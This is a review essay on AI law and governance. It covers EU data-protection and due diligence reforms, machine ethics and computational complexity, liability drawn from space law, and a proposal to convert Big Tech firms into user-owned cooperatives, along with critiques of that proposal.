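One proposed change would define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. The definition (quoted in full in Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*) would require research to follow the ethical standards of its field and to aim at increasing society's knowledge and wellbeing. This would write much of the Supervisor's second and third tests into law, and so supports Završnik's view that law and ethics depend on each other. But the definition would also allow research to pursue a commercial interest, without specifying how much is too much.

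Wyber, who writes on behalf of researchers and libraries, reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about how to define research. One of the two members leading the negotiations wants to limit the definition to independent work in the public interest. Some others want it to state that training AI can count as research, while others want it to state that it cannot. In November 2026, Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* argued for defining research by its nature and methods, whatever its likely application, and for keeping rigorous ethical standards.

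A second change could make the research exception less important. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed that developers should be able to use personal data to build and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that many companies already rely on this basis for training, but its legality is disputed. The new rule would give both the laboratory and a company building a commercial product a firmer legal basis, and the company would not have to show that it was doing research or following any ethical standards.

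Schrems has condemned the proposals, warning in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies. However, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council left the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged. The Commission had wanted to narrow that definition, and a narrower one might have helped the laboratory's second defence.

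None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) and must then negotiate with the Council.

### Can a computer make ethical decisions?

If engineers need more precise guidance, one option is to program ethics into the software. In chapter 7, Ljupčo Todorovski, a computer scientist at Ljubljana, describes two ways to attempt this. Programmers can write an ethical theory as logical rules or train a system on examples of human judgements.

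Guarini took the second approach in 2006, training a small neural network on 22 cases that people had labelled as permissible or impermissible. It generalised well to 62 new cases, including suicides, which were absent from the training set. But the network could not give reasons. If a character called Jill appeared more often in the training cases than one called Jack, it might also label the same act permissible for Jill but impermissible for Jack. Todorovski sees this as a version of an old philosophical mistake, deriving what people ought to do from what they actually do.

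Systems based on logical rules can explain their decisions, but some ethical theories require too much calculation. Lindner and colleagues (2020) studied how hard it is for a program to decide whether a plan of action is permissible. A program that applies fixed duties can check a plan quickly, but a utilitarian program has to check whether another plan would have had a better outcome. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion plans. Lindner and colleagues proved that the utilitarian problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it.

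This result is useful because it suggests that software can check a prohibition more easily than it can weigh consequences, and the GDPR's balancing of interests requires weighing. But it applies to the worst case, and a car choosing between three manoeuvres could compare them quickly.

Todorovski also ranks two problems in the wrong order of difficulty. He says a general rule against causing harm is harder to apply than Isaac Asimov's stricter rule, which also forbids a robot to allow harm it could prevent. But the results he cites place the general rule in the complexity class co-NP and Asimov's rule among the hardest problems in PSPACE, which contains all of co-NP. This implies that Asimov's rule is at least as hard to apply.

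### Borrowing from space law

Neither law nor ethics will prevent every accident, so someone also has to decide who pays for the damage. In chapter 9, Ramuš Cvetkovič and Drobnjak look to space law for ideas about regulating AI on Earth. They describe systems that steer satellites away from collisions, and point out that a failure would raise the question of who is liable.

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. A claimant has to prove fault for damage in orbit. An inactive Russian satellite and a working American one collided in 2009, producing almost 2,000 pieces of debris larger than ten centimetres, but no state made a claim under the convention.

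Space law's rule for damage on the ground is attractive for AI because a victim would not have to show what went wrong inside an opaque system. The rest of the arrangement would be harder to carry over. Space law makes states answer for their companies' activities, which is feasible because launches are conspicuous and relatively few, although states still register some objects late or not at all. Software is much easier to copy and modify than a spacecraft, and companies in different countries may have contributed to a single system.

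The EU has achieved a similar result differently. Its revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, make manufacturers pay for injuries and property damage caused by defective software. Victims do not have to prove fault, but they must still show that the software was defective and caused the harm. Courts can presume this when the technology makes it too difficult to prove. These rules would not help the people in the laboratory's photographs, who have suffered no injury or property damage.

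## What do AI companies owe the public, and should their users own them?

Product liability makes a company pay after its software has injured somebody. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (chapter 8), Lane (2023) asks what companies owe people before that happens. Human-rights treaties bind only states, so companies owe people nothing directly under them (p. 187). A state must protect people from companies, usually by passing laws, and a victim can complain to an international human-rights court that the state failed to do so. But the court will examine what the state did and rarely explain what the company should have done.

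### Human rights due diligence

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights fill part of this gap. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011. Eight years earlier, a draft that would have given companies duties similar to those of states had met heavy opposition. The Guiding Principles are soft law. Under them, every company should respect human rights in its own operations and its business relationships, and cannot make up for violations by giving to charity.

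A company should first adopt a public commitment to human rights, approved by its most senior managers. It should then carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for its effects on people's rights. It should also help remedy any harm it causes or contributes to.

Suppose a company sells universities software that watches students through their webcams during exams and flags suspected cheating. Due diligence has four steps (pp. 191–192), which the company would repeat for as long as it sells the product:

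- It identifies the risks. The company tests whether the software loses track of darker faces or flags students who have tics, and asks students what else could go wrong. It also examines its suppliers, such as the firm that labels its training videos.
- It acts on what it finds. Engineers might retrain the model, and sales staff might stop promising that it detects cheating reliably. Contracts could require a person to review every flag.
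- It tracks the results, for example by comparing how often the software flags different groups each term.
- It tells people about the risks and its response, and explains to students how to complain.

Lane takes more detailed advice from two documents published in 2018. The Toronto Declaration, by Amnesty International and the digital-rights organisation Access Now, advises companies not to deploy a system whose risks are too high or impossible to reduce. If the exam software could not treat disabled students fairly, the company should abandon it. The declaration also asks companies to publish samples of their training data, but Lane points out that it omits any safeguards for the people in those samples (p. 195), who could include students filmed in their bedrooms.

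The other document, by the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, recommends testing safeguards against several possible futures. For example, a right to refuse webcam monitoring might be adequate while exam halls are open, but of little use if a pandemic closes them.

Lane finds several obstacles to all this (pp. 197–200). Developers can't always predict how an AI system will behave, and it is even harder to predict how the people using it will behave. A university might treat every flag as proof of cheating, against the company's instructions. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that contributes to a harm is expected to help with a remedy, but a company that is only linked to the harm through its product is not. The exam company could belong in either group, depending on what its salespeople told the university. The cause might also lie in the algorithm, the training data or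 the way the university used the software, and it is hard to tell which when the system is opaque. Finally, a system may affect too many people for an ordinary complaints procedure to handle.

Lane therefore asks for more specific guidance, and some has since appeared. In 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights explained how the Guiding Principles apply to governments and companies that buy AI from others, which would include the university. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has written guidance for companies that develop or use AI. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* gives its publication date as 19 February 2026. In *A new OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch calls the guidance useful but complains that it fails to identify many of the human and environmental risks. A list of known risks would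 help most at the first step of due diligence, because a company that overlooks a problem then will not go on to fix it.

### The EU's due diligence law

All of this guidance is voluntary. According to ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, the UN Working Group observed in 2025 that states were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation. The EU had adopted such legislation in 2024, with a directive on corporate due diligence that covers AI companies along with all others. But five days after the OECD guidance appeared, the EU adopted a second directive that greatly reduced the first.

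The original law would eventually have covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above 450 million euros. The revised one applies to those with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above 1.5 billion. Companies from outside the EU are covered if their turnover within the EU exceeds 1.5 billion, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026). Google and Microsoft are large enough to be covered, but a European developer with 500 employees is too small, regardless of what its software does.

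Companies above the threshold must broadly survey where serious harm is most likely, using information reasonably available to them, and then investigate those areas in depth. They must deal with the worst problems first, consult the people affected at certain stages, and run a complaints procedure. As a last resort, they must suspend business with a partner that continues to cause harm, unless that would make matters worse. They must review their measures at least every five years, which is a long interval given how quickly AI changes.

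National authorities can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The revision removed the EU's rules on when victims can sue, which now depends on national law. A victim who wins must still receive full compensation. Member states have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029.

For AI, the definition of a company's "chain of activities" may matter more than any of these changes. It includes suppliers, but on the customers' side it includes only businesses that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, so a university's use of exam software would probably not be covered. The developer's own design work is covered, but many of Lane's difficult cases arise after the sale.

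### Why Simončič and Jerele want a change of ownership

Due diligence leaves the same people in charge of the company. In Chapter 10 of *Artificial Intelligence, Social Harms and Human Rights*, Simončič and Jerele argue that this control is the problem. They blame much of AI's social harm on the concentration of AI development in nine companies, which they call Big Tech: Google, Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft in the United States, and Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba in China.

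The argument is that a company with many users collects a lot of data, which improves its AI and attracts more users. Training AI also requires computing power, which most organisations rent. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 61% of the cloud computing market in 2021 (p. 243), and a customer that has built its systems on one company's cloud may find it hard to leave. The same companies fund university research and hire the researchers. These companies, which answer to shareholders, can therefore largely decide which AI gets built.

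Simončič and Jerele cite a 2020 report by a US congressional subcommittee which found that Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook had monopoly power. They also present a counterargument, at least for Facebook, that its service is free and has plausible substitutes (p. 243). In 2024, a US court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but in November 2025 another ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, had no monopoly in social networking, partly because it competes with TikTok and YouTube.

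The chapter attributes several harms to this concentration (pp. 246–249):

- Workers may lose their jobs. The estimates it cites of how many American workers are at high risk of automation within 20 years range from 14% to 54%, which is too wide to be much use.
- Inequality rises as profits go to a few owners, who gained 637 billion dollars during the first part of the pandemic.
- Personalised advertising, bots and false news can manipulate voters.
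- Unrepresentative companies build biased systems. Women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google.
- Data centres consume energy and rely on polluting diesel generators and batteries for backup. The chapter's figure of 7% of the world's energy use comes from a 2017 Greenpeace report and covers the whole IT sector, of which AI was a small part.

User ownership would affect some of these harms more than others. A search engine owned by its users would still need electricity, and its members might welcome automation that made services cheaper. The argument for user ownership is stronger for manipulation, because a company that sells advertising profits from keeping people online longer than they would choose.

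Simončič and Jerele welcome regulation but suspect that many proposed reforms would "merely widen the circle" at the top (p. 241). They think breaking up Big Tech is essential but could produce more medium-sized companies that behave the same way (p. 256). The Google case gives this some support. In September 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser and instead ordered it to share some search data with competitors, which helps other companies but gives users no control. Simončič and Jerele also reject nationalisation, because governments are open to industry lobbying and because they fear state ownership could lead to the kind of social control they see in China (p. 254).

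### The study of 100 machine-learning papers

The chapter's main evidence on research is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues. They took the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008–09 and half from 2018–19. A team of six read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every sentence that presented a quality as desirable. They also recorded whether the paper connected its work to a need in society, whether it discussed possible harm, and who employed and funded its authors. Two people independently assessed 40% of the papers. They agreed substantially about social needs and harms, but only moderately about the values in individual papers.

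The chapter cites the version published in 2022, but many of its figures differ from those in that version:

| Share of papers | Chapter 10 | Birhane and colleagues, as published |
|---|---|---|
| With ties to any company, 2008/09 | 43% | 45% |
| With ties to any company, 2018/19 | 79% | 79% |
| With ties to Big Tech, 2008/09 | 11% | 21% |
| With ties to Big Tech, 2018/19 | 58% | 66% |
| That mention a need in society | 29% | 32% |
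| That rigorously connect their work to one | 3% | 4% |
| That do not mention possible harm | 98% | 98% |
| That present performance as desirable | 87% | 96% |

The chapter's numbers match an earlier stage of the analysis, which also appears in Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). Birhane and colleagues counted 67 distinct values in the first version, released in June 2021, and 59 in the published one. In the published figures, Big Tech's presence tripled instead of growing fivefold, but it was higher at both the start and the end than in the earlier figures, so the chapter's argument still holds.

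The study gives good evidence that influential papers rarely discussed their social consequences, but weaker evidence that Big Tech was the reason. Birhane and colleagues call the growth of corporate ties "consistent with" values that centralise power, and do not claim to have shown that one caused the other. University researchers also build careers on better performance and novel methods, and might continue to do so if Google had new owners. The newest papers it examined date from 2019, a year before NeurIPS began to require a statement on broader impacts.

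Big Tech seems to have funded a larger share of highly cited AI papers than of AI papers overall. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences and found that companies had funded 11% of those from 2020 and 9% of those from 2022. These shares are far below the 66% that Birhane and colleagues found, partly because Gnewuch and Ruas counted only funding that papers acknowledged, while Birhane and colleagues also counted authors who worked for a company. But papers with industry funding were three times as likely to be highly cited as papers with other funding.

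### The seven principles

Simončič and Jerele propose turning Big Tech companies into cooperatives. A cooperative is an enterprise that belongs to its members, each of whom has one vote whatever their stake. The modern movement dates from 1844, when a group in Rochdale, in the north of England, founded a society whose rules became the basis of seven international principles. About 12% of the world's people now belong to a cooperative (p. 252). The chapter mostly explains the principles in general terms (pp. 252–253), but a search engine can illustrate what each would change:

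- Voluntary and open membership would let anyone who used the search engine join. Simončič and Jerele hope that a more diverse membership would lead to AI that represents more of humanity.
- Democratic member control would let members elect the board and vote on major policies, such as whether to sell AI to armies.
- Under member economic participation, members contribute capital, receive a limited return and decide what to do with any surplus. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about 100 billion dollars in 2024. Divided among the 4 billion users the chapter mentions, that is 25 dollars each.
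- Autonomy and independence would prevent an outside investor or a government from deciding which AI the company developed.
- Education, training and information would oblige the company to teach members how its systems worked, which they would need to know before voting on them.
- Cooperation among cooperatives could mean sharing data and computing power with similar organisations, where a commercial company might try to lock them in.
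- Concern for the community would commit the company to the sustainable development of the places where it operated, including those that supply its data centres with water and power.

### Would it work?

The chapter itself discusses several difficulties with cooperatives (pp. 254–256). Lenders consider them risky, and most investors want a company that puts their profits first. Simončič and Jerele reply that a cooperative whose main expense is wages may not need much capital. That is true of a web-design firm, but the most advanced AI requires enormous spending on chips and data centres. They also suggest government subsidies, which is hard to reconcile with their distrust of governments that the industry lobbies.

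Cooperatives must also compete with ordinary companies, which may treat their workers worse and charge less. Mondragon, a Spanish group of worker cooperatives with more than 80,000 employees, shows that they can grow large. But it struggled to attract senior managers and had to widen its pay ratio from 1:5 to 1:12, which is still very equal by the standards of large American companies. An AI cooperative would have more trouble recruiting, since its competitors pay leading researchers millions.

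Members might not take part, either. In a survey from Slovenia's years under Yugoslav self-management, 50.6% of respondents had never attended a meeting of their workers' council. Simončič and Jerele conclude that about half the workforce was actively involved, but this is too generous, because it counts anyone who had attended even once.

Both examples concern workers who own their workplace, whereas the chapter proposes that Big Tech should belong to the people who produce its data (p. 254), meaning mainly its users. A factory worker knows the business and depends on it for a living, but someone who uses a search engine for a few minutes a day has much less reason to study the company's finances.

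Facebook tried something similar in 2009, when it promised to treat users' votes on its policies as binding if at least 30% of active users took part. In November 2012 it proposed to abolish these votes, among other changes. Around 670,000 people voted and about 88% opposed the changes, but Facebook had over a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1% and the changes went ahead. A cooperative would presumably try harder to get people to vote, but each member would still have little influence. If 4 billion members each tossed a coin to choose between two options, one member's chance of breaking a tie would be about 1 in 80,000. If opinion were split even 51 to 49, the chance would be practically zero.

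Members could still remove a bad board, which would be a real improvement on having no vote. But in practice, power would pass to delegates and professional managers. The cooperative would also have to stop bots from voting, perhaps by checking every member's identity, which would mean collecting even more personal data. A majority could vote for features that endanger a minority, so members would still need human-rights law to protect them from one another.

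The proposal does least for people who are harmed by a system they do not use. A job applicant, for example, may never have heard of the company whose software rejected them. If membership depends on producing data, the applicant might qualify, as might someone whose photograph the company had collected from the web, but a family living beside a noisy data centre would not. Under the seventh principle, the cooperative should care about such people, but they do not get a vote. Due diligence serves them better, because companies must consult the people their products affect, including non-customers, although companies don't have to follow their advice. Some cooperatives reserve votes for several groups, such as workers, users and local residents. Simončič and Jerele suggest something close to this, with different forms of involvement for workers and users (pp. 253–254), but they do not extend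 it to outsiders.

The largest gap in the proposal is how ownership would pass to users. Simončič and Jerele admit that readers may dismiss the idea as "a fool's daydream" and that it is hard to imagine the owners giving up their power (p. 256). Buying them out would be expensive. Alphabet's market value passed 3 trillion dollars in September 2025, or 750 dollars for each of 4 billion users, many of whom are poor. A government that took the shares without compensation would probably lose in court, since the American constitution and the ECHR, a human-rights treaty, both protect property, including that of companies.

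### New companies and public alternatives

The chapter's list of nine companies now looks dated because it omits OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. Their rise shows that newcomers could still challenge Big Tech in 2022, but they needed its money and computing power. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic.

OpenAI also tested whether an unusual legal structure can keep investors from taking control. It began as a non-profit, whose board kept legal control after OpenAI created a commercial arm. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Under a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's board but held only about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. A cooperative's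 members could be in the same position as the 2023 board, with the legal right to decide but dependent on staff and suppliers who could leave.

Public alternatives have made more progress than the conversion of Big Tech. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and code are open to anyone. It was less capable than the best commercial models, and its users can modify it but have no vote on its development. The same month, California passed a law to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, though building it depends on later funding. Simončič and Jerele mention a campaign for a similar national resource in the United States (pp. 257–258). A pilot of that resource began in 2024, but it relies partly on contributions from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and other companies whose dominance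 it might have reduced.

Cooperatives have done best with specialised AI. READ-COOP, a European cooperative founded in 2019, runs Transkribus, a program that reads historical handwriting. The cooperative grew out of EU-funded research, so it did not have to raise all its capital from members. Its members are institutions, including archives, libraries and universities, with a professional interest in how well the software works. A search engine with 4 billion users would have neither advantage.
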